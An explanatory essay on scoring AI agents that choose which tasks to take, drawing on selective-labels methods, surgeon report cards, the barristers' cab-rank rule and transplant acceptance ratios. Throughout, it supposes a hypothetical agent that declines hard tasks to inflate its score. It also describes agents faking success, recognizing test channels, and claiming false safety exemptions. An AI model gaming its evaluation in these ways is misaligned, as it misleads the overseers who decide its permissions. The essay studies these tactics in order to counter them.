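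Computer scientists call a related difficulty the selective-labels problem. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) gives the example of bail, where a court learns whether a defendant misses a hearing only if a judge releases that defendant. A comparison between an algorithm's decisions and the judge's therefore lacks outcomes for defendants the algorithm would release but the judge jailed. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) notes that medicine has long had a version of the problem. Doctors order a definitive test mainly for patients they already suspect are ill, so a study that includes only those patients can misjudge how accurate a quicker test is.

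Lakkaraju and colleagues formalized the problem for machine learning in 2017 and proposed a partial solution. Suppose a court assigns cases to judges at random and the most lenient judge releases 90% of defendants. To test an algorithm that would release 80%, a researcher starts with the people this judge released and removes those the algorithm rates riskiest until the rest make up 80% of all the judge's defendants. Everyone left has a known outcome, so the researcher can count how many missed a hearing and compare the result with that of a judge who also releases 80%.

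The method can't evaluate an algorithm that would release more people than the most lenient judge. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that some cases never get an outcome because every expert makes the same decision about them. In these settings, it is therefore rarely reasonable to assume that every case has some chance of selection. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) still derives only a range of possible answers when the decision-maker knows things that the data omit, and it needs stronger assumptions to get a single number.

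One judge's cases can stand in for another's because whether a released defendant returns to court depends mostly on the defendant. But whether a task succeeds depends on which agent does it, so A's 70% on hard tasks is weak evidence about B's 40%. The closest equivalent of a lenient judge is a second copy of B instructed to accept more work. A company that runs its own agents could easily create one, since the tests of robot-controlling models showed that prompts affect how often models decline. The company must change only the instructions about accepting tasks, because a prompt that also changed how B works would make the comparison invalid.

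### Exams that let candidates choose questions

Some exams let candidates choose one of two essay questions. Suppose those who answer the first average 7 out of 10, and those who answer the second average 5. The second question may be harder, or weaker candidates may have chosen it. The examiner can't tell which is true from the results, because they don't include answers to the questions that candidates skipped.

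In *On Examinee Choice in Educational Testing* (1994), Wainer and Thissen argued that making scores on different questions comparable requires assumptions about how candidates would have done on the questions they skipped, which no one can test from the exam data. A compulsory section helps because examiners can compare candidates who did equally well on it but chose different essays. This comparison still assumes that, among such candidates, those who chose a question did no better on it than those who avoided it would have. A candidate who picks an essay on the one novel they have read violates this assumption, as does an agent that picks tasks that suit its tools.

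Standard item response theory has the same weakness, because it treats a skipped task as if the agent had never received it.

### Finding an instrument for agents

Anyone who scores AI agents has several possible sources of the variation that these methods need.

| Source | How it changes what the agent takes | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Spare capacity | A busy agent turns down tasks that it would take in a quiet week | The agent may do worse work when busy, or only claim to be busy |
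| Queue order | A task that arrives late finds the agent full | Someone may put difficult or urgent tasks first |
| Random routing | Chance decides which agent gets an offer | The agent can still decline it |
| Random bonuses | Extra pay persuades the agent to take some tasks it would refuse | The agent may also spend more time or computing power on them |

The scorer can partly check an instrument by comparing the recorded difficulty of tasks in busy and quiet weeks, much as the ambulance study compared patients' recorded characteristics. It should also check whether the agent's computing budget or tools changed with its workload. If B gets twice as much computing time per task in quiet weeks, the extra time may raise its success rate and hide the effect of taking worse tasks.

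Capacity and queue order have a more basic limit, because they change an agent's decisions only on tasks that it sometimes takes. A full queue makes it decline some of those tasks, so these sources can show whether B becomes choosier when it is busy. They provide no results for the 150 tasks that B refuses even when its queue is empty.

Random routing makes the tasks offered to different agents comparable, which is rarely true of the patients at different hospitals. It works like ambulance assignment only if the agent must accept every task it is sent. If B can send a task back, the scorer can still count the outcome of every task first routed to B, including those that another agent finishes. That measures how well the client does by offering work to B first, but not how B would do if the client sent it everything and had no other agent to fall back on.

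A large enough bonus can get an agent to accept tasks it would otherwise refuse. To reach 80% acceptance of hard tasks, B would have to accept 90 more, each with a 10% chance of success, and its raw score would fall from 93.0% to 82.1%. If B needs a score above 90% to get certain permissions, the bonus would have to be worth more to B than those permissions. The scorer could instead leave the bonus tasks out of the public score and use them only to estimate the correction, but B would still have a reason to refuse them if it knew that the correction affected its permissions.

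### When the agent knows about the correction

A statistical correction describes how an agent behaved in the past, but the agent or its developer may behave differently once a permission depends on the correction. Economists call this the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who argued in the 1970s that models fitted under one government policy can fail under a new one because people change their behavior in response.

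Suppose the scorer runs an experiment and finds the right correlation for B, 0.42. With this value, the selection model uses B's 70% success rate on accepted hard tasks to estimate, correctly, that B would succeed on 40% of all hard tasks. B's developer then releases a version that is no better at hard tasks overall but is better at predicting which ones it will complete. It still accepts 30 of the 300 hard tasks and now succeeds on 27. With the old correlation, the model estimates that B would succeed on 67% of all hard tasks, which raises B's score from 77.8% to 86.0% even though its true average hasn't changed.

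Training an agent to judge its own chances of success is useful, but it makes the correction out of date even if the developer doesn't intend that. A developer could also undermine the correction deliberately. If they learn that the scorer compares busy and quiet weeks, they can have the agent accept more hard tasks in quiet weeks, but only ones it expects to complete. Its success rate would then stay level as it accepted more work, and the model would wrongly classify the agent as unselective.

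Surgeons and hospitals can also respond to a formula, as in the New York dispute over exaggerated risk factors. But an agent's judgment can change overnight with a new model or prompt, rather than over years as a surgeon's does. The scorer would therefore have to re-estimate the correction for each version of the agent, using variation that the scorer controls and the agent cannot predict.

Some economists have looked for measures that providers can't improve by choosing patients. *Can Ranking Hospitals on the Basis of Patients' Travel Distances Improve Quality* proposes ranking hospitals by how far their patients travel, on the theory that people will go further for better care. Among elderly patients with heart attacks and strokes in 1994 and 1999, this ranking was correlated with true quality and distinguished between hospitals. The equivalent for an agent would be how long clients wait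 for it or how much extra they pay. But clients who have seen only B's 93.0% score might well wait for B, so the measure would help only if clients learned about agents from their own experience.

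## Requiring agents to take tasks they would decline

Statistical corrections fail for agent B because its record has no results for the 150 hard tasks it always refuses. A scorer can get some of those results by making B take tasks it would decline. A rule could require B to accept every task, accept a random share of the tasks it would decline, or keep its acceptance rate above a floor. The scorer could also leave B free to refuse but count acceptance in its score. The table assumes that whenever a rule lets B refuse tasks, B refuses the ones it is most likely to fail.

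| Rule | What B does | B's score | What B can still avoid | Added failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | Takes all 1,000 tasks | 77.8% | Nothing | 171 |
| Accept a random share of declined tasks | Takes 60 of the 270 | 77.8%, give or take 3 points | 210 tasks, but this doesn't raise its expected score | 38 |
| Accept at least 90% of offers | Takes 200 of the 300 hard tasks | 85.3% | 100 tasks with a 10% chance of success | 81 |
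| Score acceptance as well as success | Depends on what acceptance is worth to B | 93.0% if B changes nothing | Up to 270 tasks | None if B changes nothing |

Requiring an agent to accept every task gives the right score but loses the most successes. Clients would get 90 fewer successes than if the 270 declined tasks went to agent A.

A minimum acceptance rate is less burdensome but leaves B's score 7.5 points too high, because B declines the tasks it is most likely to fail. A minimum of 73% or lower would change nothing, since B already accepts that many. A separate minimum for hard tasks works better. If B had to accept 80% of them, it would succeed on 47.5% of the hard tasks it took, and its difficulty-adjusted score would be about 80%.

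The simplest way to include refusals in a score is to count each one as a failure. B would then score 67.9% if it kept refusing and 77.8% if it took every task, so it would attempt anything it had a chance of completing, even if failing could do damage. Partial credit for refusals reduces this problem. If a refusal earned 0.3 of a success, B would take the 150 hard tasks it is more likely to complete and refuse the rest, sparing clients 135 failures. Its score would be 80.8%, but 4.5 points of that would be credit for refusals, so the result would no longer be a success rate.

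### A random sample of declined tasks

The scorer first lets B respond to every offer as it normally would, then draws 60 of the 270 declined tasks at random and requires B to attempt them. On average, B succeeds at 22 of the 60, or 36.7%. The scorer substitutes this rate for the unknown success rate in the formula behind the worst-case bounds, which gives 0.930 × 0.73 + 0.367 × 0.27, or 77.8%, B's true average. Difficulty adjustment left B at 86.8%. The sample gives a more accurate score because B doesn't choose which of the declined tasks get a result. The scorer doesn't need to know how B chooses tasks. If B's developer makes it better at picking tasks it can complete, B will succeed less often, on average, at the tasks it declines, and the sample will reflect that.

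The 95% margin of error depends mostly on the size of the sample:

| Declined tasks drawn | Margin of error for B's score | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | ±5.5 points | 13 |
| 60 | ±2.9 points | 38 |
| 120 | ±1.7 points | 76 |
| All 270 | None | 171 |

Even 20 tasks would usually be enough to rank A above B, because their true averages are 10.4 points apart.

The sample also removes the incentive to refuse hard tasks, because B's expected score is now 77.8% whatever it declines. B can keep refusing tasks when that is better for the client, and the 210 that the scorer doesn't draw can go to A. But each result in the sample stands for 4.5 declined tasks, so one failure there lowers B's score by 0.45 points instead of 0.1. An owner who dislikes that risk may have B accept more tasks, which doesn't harm the estimate.

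The scorer has to count every task it draws. Suppose B leaves 10 of the 60 unfinished, all of which it would have failed, and the scorer drops them. B's success rate in the sample becomes 22 out of 50, and its score rises to 79.8%. Unfinished tasks should count as failures unless the client or the scorer kept the agent from finishing.

### Barristers and emergency rooms

Barristers in England and Wales, who argue most cases in the higher courts, have a professional duty to accept work, called the cab-rank rule. Solicitors, who deal with clients directly, usually hire barristers. The Legal Services Board's *Reflections on the cab rank rules* (2023) reproduces the rule, which requires a self-employed barrister to accept a case from a solicitor or other professional client if it suits the barrister's experience and field, whatever the barrister thinks of the client or the client's guilt. Among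 other exceptions, the barrister may refuse if the case clashes with an existing commitment in their diary, nobody has offered a proper fee, or the solicitor is an unacceptable credit risk.

Some of these exceptions are hard for a client to check. Legal Futures' *“Relatively straightforward” for barristers to avoid cab-rank rule* reports that the Board, which oversees the regulators of lawyers, called it "relatively straightforward" for a barrister to use them to avoid an unwanted client. A client normally can't see a barrister's diary and may not be able to test whether a fee is reasonable. The Board relied on anecdotes to say that avoiding clients is easy, but its point about what clients can see doesn't depend on them.

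Flood and Hviid (2013) were harsher in an earlier evaluation for the Board, *The Cab Rank Rule*. They called the rule "virtually unenforceable" because nobody would notice most breaches. Their interviews suggest that barristers avoid cases more because of low pay than because the client is unpopular. In some criminal cases, a defense barrister received £203 for all the work if the defendant pleaded guilty before the trial got under way. The clerks who manage barristers' work said they avoided such cases where they could. At the time, the profession didn't treat the standard fees for publicly funded criminal defense and family cases as proper fees, so barristers could refuse much of the work that poor clients needed.

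The evaluation rests on 15 interviews and a search of published material, so it is weak evidence of how often barristers break the rule. Flood and Hviid reported that the regulator had no disciplinary findings under the rule, though they found a newspaper report of a barrister who had to pay £1,000 for refusing a gay client's immigration case. The regulator later found six complaints on its database, one of them upheld. There may be few complaints because breaches go unnoticed or because most barristers obey the rule.

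The rule limits some evasions. A barrister can't reject a fee as too low without having made or answered a fee proposal within a reasonable time, and must consider alternatives such as payment in advance before refusing a solicitor as a credit risk. A scorer can limit more of them because it can see more of an agent's work than a client can see of a barrister's.

| Reason for refusing | How it can hide a choice | What a scorer can do |
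|---|---|---|
| Fully booked | The client can't see the diary | Count the agent's running jobs, and ask why the owner can't start another copy |
| Fee too low | The agent asks more than any client would pay | Set the price of required tasks in advance |
| Outside its field | The agent defines its field to exclude hard work | Fix the categories of work before offers arrive |
| Client may not pay | Nobody can disprove the doubt | Hold the client's payment until the work is done |

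An agent can also lose tasks unintentionally by asking too high a price, as GPT-5.2 did in Fradkin and Krishnan's auctions. If required tasks have a fixed price, the scorer gets a result whether the agent would have declined deliberately or overpriced by mistake.

A duty to accept work can also drive people out of a market. The Bar Standards Board, which regulates barristers, considered extending the cab-rank rule to clients who hire a barrister without a solicitor, but decided that this would be more likely to create a barrier to access. Legal Futures' *“Complete backing” for not extending cab-rank rule to public access work* reported that everyone who responded to the board's consultation agreed that barristers might stop offering this work. Owners of agents could likewise move to a marketplace without mandatory tasks. A marketplace could make this less likely by paying for the sampled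 tasks itself. A company that runs its own agents doesn't face the problem.

In *Rebooting the Cab Rank Rule as a Limited Universal Service Obligation*, Higgins proposes a duty closer to the random share. Every practicing lawyer would give a small percentage of their billable hours, at a regulated fee, to people who need a lawyer and can't get one privately. This would spread the burden over the whole profession, including solicitors, who outnumbered self-employed barristers by about ten to one in 2014. But it would select clients by need, so their cases would not be a fair sample of the cases the lawyer turns away. A scorer who wants an unbiased estimate has to draw the tasks at random.

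American hospitals have a stricter duty in emergencies. The Emergency Medical Treatment and Labor Act of 1986 requires almost every hospital with an emergency department to examine anyone who comes in for emergency care, and to stabilize those who have an emergency, whether or not they can pay. If the hospital can't stabilize a patient, it may transfer them when a doctor certifies that the benefits outweigh the risks. A hospital with the right specialists must accept the transfer if it has room. The duty generally ends when the patient is stable, and a hospital can avoid most of it by closing its emergency department.

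The law requires hospitals to provide care but leaves the choice of treatment largely to doctors. New York hospitals already had this duty in the years when heart attack patients there were less likely to get angioplasty than patients in other states. A hospital could accept a patient without providing the procedure that counted toward a cardiologist's score. An agent that must accept every task can similarly avoid a scored result by asking questions until the client gives up, or by handing the task to a person. A rule requiring acceptance therefore has to cover every step up to the scored result.

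### Why transplant programs are now scored on acceptance

Transplant medicine has the closest precedent for scoring acceptance. Since at least 1987, the national Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) had identified poorly performing programs by one-year survival after a transplant. *Enhance Transplant Program Performance Monitoring System* (Shepherd, 2021) presents a network committee's case for changing this. Many people in the field thought the emphasis on survival made programs avoid risk and do fewer transplants. The committee wanted to cover more of a patient's care, so it proposed two measures of survival after a transplant, one of deaths before it, and one of how often a program accepts the organs offered to its patients.

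The acceptance measure took effect on July 27, 2023. According to UNOS's *Pre-implementation notice* (2023), the first inquiries to programs were to cover offers received in 2022. The Alliance, an organ donation nonprofit, gives the formula:

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{offers accepted} + 2}{\text{expected acceptances} + 2}$$

The expected number is how many organs programs across the country would accept from similar offers, given the quality of the organ, the patient's condition, the distance and the patient's place in line. In 2020, programs accepted about 0.8% of kidney offers. If a program with 1,000 offers was expected to accept 8 kidneys but accepted 3, its ratio is 5 divided by 10, or 0.5, because 2 is added to both numbers. This keeps the ratio from varying too much when a program has few offers. A program that was expected to accept one organ and accepted none gets 0.67 instead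 of zero.

Suppose the average agent accepts 98% of routine tasks and 60% of hard ones. At those rates, B would have accepted 866 tasks. It accepted 730, a ratio of 0.84, which makes it look only a little choosy. On hard tasks alone, it accepted 32 when the average agent would have accepted 182, a ratio of 0.18. An overall ratio can hide most of the avoidance, so a scorer should calculate one for each level of difficulty.

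The measure counts a refusal only if another program later transplants the organ, so programs have no reason to accept organs that nobody can use. The same rule for agents would ignore B's refusal of a task that no agent could do. But it would also ignore refusals of hard but feasible tasks if every agent in the market declined them to protect its score. Sampling declined tasks at random would reveal this collective avoidance.

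A program can also filter out types of organ in advance, and the offers its filters block don't affect its ratio. Shepherd describes better use of filters as an intended result, since offering organs to programs that would never take them wastes time, and kidneys deteriorate while they wait. The committee added that it did not want programs to screen out marginal organs they might accept. Yet a program can improve its ratio by screening them out, even though HRSA's *New Pre-Transplant Performance Metric Now in Effect, Offer Acceptance Rate Ratio* lists broader acceptance criteria among the measure's aims.

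Some commenters on the proposal raised this problem, warning that cautious programs might end up with high acceptance rates, while programs that consider more marginal organs would have lower ones. The committee answered that the measure adjusts for many donor and patient characteristics. This adjustment protects a program that receives many poor offers, but it doesn't add back the offers that another program's filters blocked. B's developer could likewise filter out hard tasks, so a scorer should count the tasks a filter removes as offers.

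The measure described in OPTN (2022) also excludes offers with a missing response. If a scorer copied this rule, an agent could avoid a recorded refusal by not replying.

Programs can also select patients earlier, when they decide whom to put on their waiting lists. Several people asked for a measure of this, and the committee agreed that it mattered to patients but left it out because the network had no mandate to collect the data. Before the acceptance measure took effect, the committee predicted that it would increase transplants and reduce deaths on the waiting list.

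### Testing a weak agent without harming the client

One objection to mandatory acceptance is that B may be right to refuse. If B attempts the 60 sampled tasks for real, about 38 fail, compared with 18 if A does them, so about 20 clients would be worse off so that the scorer could learn about B. The objection is stronger in surgery, where a patient assigned to the wrong surgeon could die.

A shadow run avoids this when the scorer can copy the task. The scorer saves the files and instructions as B first saw them, and gives the real task to A. It then removes any live passwords or payment details from the copy and runs a fresh instance of B on it, with B's usual tools and computing budget. The output goes through the same check as real work, but nobody uses it. If B deletes files, the originals are unaffected.

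This is fairly cheap because B is software. A company can run the 60 attempts overnight on separate copies of B without taking it away from paying work. If each attempt costs $4 in computing and $20 to grade, the whole sample costs $1,440, or $1.44 for each of the 1,000 tasks offered. Grading will often cost more than computing, especially where an expert has to judge the result. The client must also agree to let a second agent see its files, and some clients will refuse because the files are confidential.

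A shadow run can make an agent look worse than it is. B may need to ask the client a question, and in a copy of the task nobody answers unless the scorer arranges a stand-in. This would matter most on complex tasks, where Claude Code, for example, asks more questions. The scorer can measure this effect by also giving B shadow runs of some tasks it accepted and did for real. If B completes 93% of these in ordinary work but only 85% in shadow runs, the setup probably lowers its completion rate by about 8 points. The loss could be larger on the declined tasks, so using a better stand-in is safer than adding 8 points to B's results.

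When a task can't be copied but a mistake can be caught in time, B can do the real task and a person can check the result before anyone uses it. This works well for a report or a change to a program. The client still loses time if B's work fails and A has to start again. The reviewer must also be skilled enough to notice the failure, and on some tasks a proper check takes almost as long as doing the work.

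### Low effort, faked results and recognized tests

The owner of an agent could give required tasks less computing time, just as a barrister who has to accept a £203 case might prepare less for it. But if the results count in the score, this hurts the owner, because each extra failure lowers B's score by 0.45 points. The more likely problem is too much effort. An owner who can tell which tasks are in the sample may let B make ten attempts at each instead of one. If this raised B's success rate on them from 37% to 60%, its score would rise to 84.1%. The scorer should therefore set the same limits on time and computing for sampled tasks as for ordinary ones, and check the logs.

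An agent with a task it can't do also has more reason to fake success. If B faked success undetected on 10 of its 38 failures, its score would be 82.3%. The scorer can check more strictly here than on ordinary work, because it has 60 results to examine instead of 1,000. It can keep some tests hidden until B has finished and have experts review the successes. Letting B stop and report that it couldn't do the task also helps. The scorer should count such a report as an ordinary failure and penalize a faked result much more heavily.

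B may recognize the sampled tasks because it has just declined them. To avoid this, the scorer can give the tasks to a copy of B that has no record of declining them. The copy should get no hint that the tasks are a test. Its instructions should match those B gets in ordinary work, except that they can't offer the choice to decline.

The scorer can check whether B or its owner recognizes the channel by also using it to send some tasks that B would accept. If B does much better on these than on similar tasks in ordinary work, B or its owner is probably treating the channel differently. The check isn't conclusive, because an agent might change its behavior only on hard tasks. A copied environment may also contain clues, such as an email account that never receives a reply. Real tasks with a person checking the result have fewer such clues, so a scorer that doubts its shadow runs could have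 B do a few of the sampled tasks that way and compare the results.

### Exempting justified refusals

Some tasks shouldn't be in the sample. An agent should refuse to help break into someone's computer, and counting that refusal against it would give it a reason to comply. Refusals on safety or legal grounds therefore need an exemption. But the exemption becomes the easiest way to avoid hard work, because a claim that a task is unsafe sounds responsible and can be difficult to disprove.

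Suppose B's developer labels 90 of the 270 declined tasks as unsafe, choosing only tasks on which B has a 10% chance of success. The scorer removes them and samples from the other 180, on which B would succeed half the time. B's score on the remaining 910 tasks is 84.5%, almost 7 points above its true average, even though the sampling was random.

In 2009, Massachusetts let hospitals exclude patients from its angioplasty reports if its model omitted their extreme risks and angioplasty was their best or only option. Shahian and colleagues report that an expert panel reviewed all 26 patients whom hospitals had put in this group and accepted 7. Five years later, the panel accepted only 18.2% of such cases. But in 2009 it confirmed most of the cases that hospitals coded as last-resort treatment, which stayed in the results with an allowance for their risk. Hospitals may have been more tempted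 to claim exclusion because it removed a case entirely, or the criteria for exclusion may have been harder to apply.

Shahian and colleagues conclude that someone must review every excluded case, and suggest that other doctors could also audit the patients whom surgeons refuse. For agents, the reviewer should be independent of the owner and should see the original request. The reviewer can check every claim if there are only a few, but if there are thousands, a random sample is enough to estimate how many are false. None of B's 90 tasks is unsafe, so a careful reviewer who looked at any 20 of them would reject all 20 claims, and the scorer could then put all 90 tasks back in the pool.

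A single rejected claim for exemption should only return the task to the pool. If an agent lost its permissions over one mistaken safety refusal, it would have a reason to carry out doubtful requests. If a large share of an agent's claims are rejected, the scorer can require an outside reviewer to approve later claims before they count as exempt. The agent can still refuse the work.

The reviewer should also distinguish safety from competence as reasons for declining a task. B might decline to change a hospital's medication software because it expects to make an error. The refusal may be sensible, but it is also evidence about B's ability, which the score is supposed to measure. The task should stay in the pool, and the scorer can use a shadow run to check whether B was right.

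### Tasks that the scorer cannot copy or undo

Forcing agents to accept tasks loses most of its advantage over forcing surgeons to accept patients when the agents' actions are irreversible. An agent can't practice on a copy of a supplier who is deciding whether to accept an offer, and a payment to the wrong account may be impossible to recover. A simulation can replace the supplier, but an agent's success with a simulated supplier may not reliably predict its success with a real one.

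In some of these tasks, a person can step in before any damage is done. For example, B can prepare a payment and wait for approval, and the scorer can record whether B prepared it correctly. This doesn't work for a live negotiation, because by the time a person objects, the supplier has already heard B's offer.

The scorer can leave irreversible tasks out of the sample and report the gap. Suppose that 54 of B's 270 declined tasks are irreversible and that B would do about as well on the other 216 as on all 270. From a sample of those 216, the scorer would estimate that B could complete about 79 of them. B's overall rate would then lie between 75.8%, if it failed all 54 irreversible tasks, and 81.2%, if it completed them all, give or take sampling error. Both figures are below A's 88.2%. But the estimate gives no information about how B handles irreversible tasks, where a failure may do far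 more harm than on the sampled ones.

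## Turning the score into permissions

Someone has to decide what an agent with a given score may do. Several published designs set fixed levels of autonomy and rules for moving between them. They differ in what counts as evidence, and most leave out the tasks an agent declines.

### How current designs raise and lower autonomy

AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy* describes a scheme for companies that run agents on Amazon's cloud. The scheme scores each agent from 0 to 100 over its last 50 actions. Accuracy makes up 25% of the score, efficiency 15%, and safety, consistency and compliance 20% each. The score places the agent in one of four tiers.

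| Tier | Score | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| Probation | 0–40 | Read and list data |
| Supervised | 41–70 | Also write, with a person approving high-risk actions |
| Trusted | 71–90 | Execute and modify, with anomalies flagged for review |
| Autonomous | 91–100 | Everything, with checks only afterward |

Every new agent starts on probation, however well it did in tests. To move up, it must keep its score 5 points above the bottom of the next tier throughout a window of 50 actions, so reaching the top tier requires a score of 96. It moves down at once if its score drops to the bottom of its current tier or its safety rating falls below a separate minimum.

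The scheme doesn't count declined tasks or adjust for difficulty. Suppose agents A and B from the worked example each score 98 on everything except accuracy. A's accuracy of 88.2% gives it a total of 95.6, which leaves it in the third tier. B's accuracy of 93.0% gives it a total of 96.8, which is enough for full access.

The scheme could help to catch B because AWS adds invented cases, for which the correct behavior is known, to a small share of an agent's traffic. If some of those cases were hard and a refusal counted as a result, the results would show how B does on work it didn't choose.

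*The Digital Apprentice*, from June 2026, grants autonomy one skill at a time. An agent begins by observing, then drafts work in isolation, then submits drafts for a person's approval, and finally works alone. The main evidence is the share of its outputs that a person had to correct:

$$\rho(W) = \frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{x \in W} c(x)$$

Here $W$ is a run of consecutive outputs, and $c(x)$ is 1 if a person corrected output $x$ and 0 if not. Promotion requires this rate to be below a set limit and lower than it was three runs earlier. Demotion is automatic if the rate rises too far.

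A declined task produces no output, so it doesn't count toward the correction rate. This also distorts the requirement that an agent improve. If B took every task at first and people corrected each failure, its correction rate would be about 22%. If it then began to decline hard tasks, the rate would fall to 7%, which would look like learning. An agent that never needed a correction could not show the required fall. A low rate can also mean that reviewers have stopped paying attention, so the paper recommends occasional planted checks.

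Sato (2026), in *Progressive Trust (PT) for Agentic AI Governance Systems*, proposes a scheme that records more of what an agent hands over. Sato submitted the paper in May as a draft to the IETF, which develops technical standards for the internet, with an expiry date of November 24. The scheme rates whether an agent's confidence matches its results, whether it asks for help at the right moments, how often it reaches its goal, how rarely it has to undo its own actions, and how it adapts when the system blocks an action. After at least 20 sessions, good ratings on all five can lead to a recommendation to give the agent more authority, which a person must approve.

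Asking a person for help usually improves an agent's rating for judgment. The agent gets credit if the person approves the action or suggests a better one, and the most credit if the person stops the session. It loses a little if the person approves within 30 seconds, which suggests that the question was trivial. A stopped session also slightly lowers the agent's rating for reaching goals, but that rating makes up 20% of the overall score, while judgment makes up 25%. This sensibly encourages agents to ask for help, but an agent could also gain by handing over work that it expects to fail at.

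Sato is less clear about sessions that the agent closes. The draft defines the goal rating as the share of sessions that reached their goal, but it also lists sessions that the agent closes as neutral. Take an agent that reaches its goal in 70 of 100 sessions, closes 20 and fails in 10. Its rating is 70% if the closed sessions stay in the total and 87.5% if they don't. A task that the agent turns down before a session starts doesn't count under either reading.

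Ratings also drift toward 0.5 when an agent is inactive, covering half the distance in 30 to 60 days. This prevents an agent from relying on old successes. But low ratings drift upward too, so an agent with a poor record could improve it by refusing all work for a month. (Another rule in the draft forbids any rating from rising without new evidence, so the two rules conflict.)

Both proposals require a person to approve each promotion, but the approver can catch task selection only if the record shows it. An approver who sees a 7% correction rate and nothing else will probably promote B. Sato's summary for the approver includes the number of sessions that ended without reaching the goal, which might at least lead the approver to ask about them.

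The approver also needs to know what counted as a success. *Soei* (Khan and K S, 2026) analyzed 45 real sessions with coding agents. Of 322 to-do items that agents marked complete after editing code, 186 (57.8%) had no test or other check between the edit and the completion mark. Many of those items may have been finished correctly, but a score based on the agents' own reports would count all of them as successes.

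Feng and colleagues propose certificates based on tests instead of a work record. A third party, such as a government institute or a nonprofit, would certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. The developer would submit a working copy of the agent and a written case that it stays within that level, and the third party would test the agent privately.

One proposed test measures how much help an agent needs on tasks it doesn't choose. The evaluator first runs the agent alone, then lets a user approve its actions, then lets the user give advice, and so on until the agent reaches a required success rate. If the test used the example's mix of tasks and required 85%, A would pass without help and B would not. The resulting certificate would lapse whenever the developer changed the model, the prompts, the tools or the setting in which the agent works. Developers make such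 changes often, so they might need to renew it constantly, although Feng and colleagues suggest a faster process for minor updates.

### Utah's AI prescriber

In October 2026, Utah began a pilot that loosens supervision of an AI system as it treats more patients. The one-year program lets Nolla Health's system issue initial prescriptions for topical acne treatments (Sunil, 2026, *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*). *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) lists it as one of three new AI pilots in the state. The others cover prescription refills and care plans for pelvic floor therapy.

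*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes how physicians loosen their review of an AI's prescriptions in three stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. From then until the 500th patient, a physician reviews decisions after the AI makes them, and after that checks a weekly sample.

These numbers limit what the reviews can show. If physicians found no serious mistakes among the first 100 patients, the true rate could still be about 3%. After 500 patients, it could still be about 0.6%. Both figures apply only to the kinds of patients counted. A system that refers everyone with an unusual rash to a doctor may be doing the right thing, but 500 ordinary cases of acne would then be weak evidence of how well it would treat unusual rashes. A staged review therefore needs a count of everyone who asked for treatment, and physicians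 should check some of the referrals as well as the prescriptions.

The narrow scope of the permission reduces the danger. However good its record with acne creams, the system can't start prescribing heart medication.

### Thresholds and small samples

Sato's minimum of 20 sessions reduces the risk of promoting an agent because of a lucky start, but an agent that succeeded in all 20 could still have a true success rate of 84%.

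A stricter rule is to require the lower end of a confidence interval to exceed the threshold. For an agent with success rate $s$ on $n$ tasks, a common formula for the lower end is

$$L = \frac{s + \frac{z^2}{2n} - z\sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

where $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Suppose that a client lets an agent do hard tasks alone only if $L$ is above 60%.

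| | Successes on hard tasks | 95% interval | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, taking everything | 210 of 300 (70%) | 65–75% | Yes |
| B, taking 30 | 21 of 30 (70%) | 52–83% | No |
| B, taking all 150 it is more likely to complete | 105 of 150 (70%) | 62–77% | Yes |
| B, taking everything | 120 of 300 (40%) | 35–46% | No |

The rule stops B at first, but only because B has few results. Once B takes all 150 of the better tasks, it passes, even though its true rate on hard tasks is 40%. B could also pass without changing its behavior. If it keeps accepting 30 of every 300 hard tasks, the lower end will exceed 60% once it has accepted about 95, which would take a little over 3,000 offers of all kinds.

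The random sample of declined tasks closes this gap. Adding 60 of these tasks changes the interval for B on all hard tasks to roughly 30 to 50%, so B fails.

Frequent checks also weaken the rule. An agent whose true rate is exactly 60% has about a 2.5% chance of passing any one check. If the scorer checks it every month on new results, it has about a 26% chance of passing at least once in a year. An agent that can request a review after a good month has an even better chance. The scorer can guard against this by fixing the review dates in advance and requiring an agent to pass twice in a row.

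### How the scoring rule affects avoidance

*Evaluating Skilled Experts* (Fong, 2007) discusses a 2003 model by the economists Ely and Välimäki in which concern for reputation makes good experts act badly. Drivers take their cars to a mechanic, and only the mechanic can tell whether a car needs a tune-up or a new engine. Bad mechanics always replace the engine. Good mechanics want to do the right repair, but even when a car needs a new engine, replacing it makes them look more like bad mechanics. To protect their reputation, they may do a tune-up instead. Drivers who expect this stay away, and the market can collapse.

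The same thing could happen to a careful agent that refers risky payments to a person. If clients take these referrals as a sign of weakness, the agent has a reason to make the payments itself. Ely and Välimäki found that the problem disappears if a single overseer judges the expert over a long period and both are patient enough. A company that runs its own agents is closer to this case than a marketplace where clients come and go.

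Fong's own model looks for the scoring rule that is best for patients when surgeons can secretly avoid risky ones. Each surgeon is either good or bad and knows which. Their results build up over time according to

$$dX_t = \mu(a,\theta)\,dt + \sigma\,dZ_t$$

Here $X$ is the running total of results, $\theta$ is the surgeon's type, and $a$ is 1 if the surgeon avoids risky patients and 0 if not. The last term is luck. Avoidance raises $\mu$ by an amount $k$, which is larger for bad surgeons. It also has a cost to the surgeon, $\zeta$, such as the trouble of identifying risky patients and arranging other treatment. If $Y$ is how strongly the score responds to results, a surgeon avoids risky patients when

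$$Y k \ge \zeta$$

A less sensitive score therefore causes less avoidance, but it also takes longer to identify bad surgeons.

Under Fong's best rule for good surgeons, each result counts heavily while a surgeon's score is low (the "hot seat") and less once it is higher (the "benefit of the doubt"). A surgeon whose score reaches the top gets tenure, after which results no longer matter, and one whose score falls to zero permanently loses their license. Even a good surgeon who cares only about patients avoids risky cases while in the hot seat, because this makes it easier to tell good surgeons from bad ones, which helps future patients.

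Bad surgeons get a separate rule, under which they avoid risky patients until they gain tenure or lose their license. Fong intends this, assuming that these patients do better with another surgeon or treatment.

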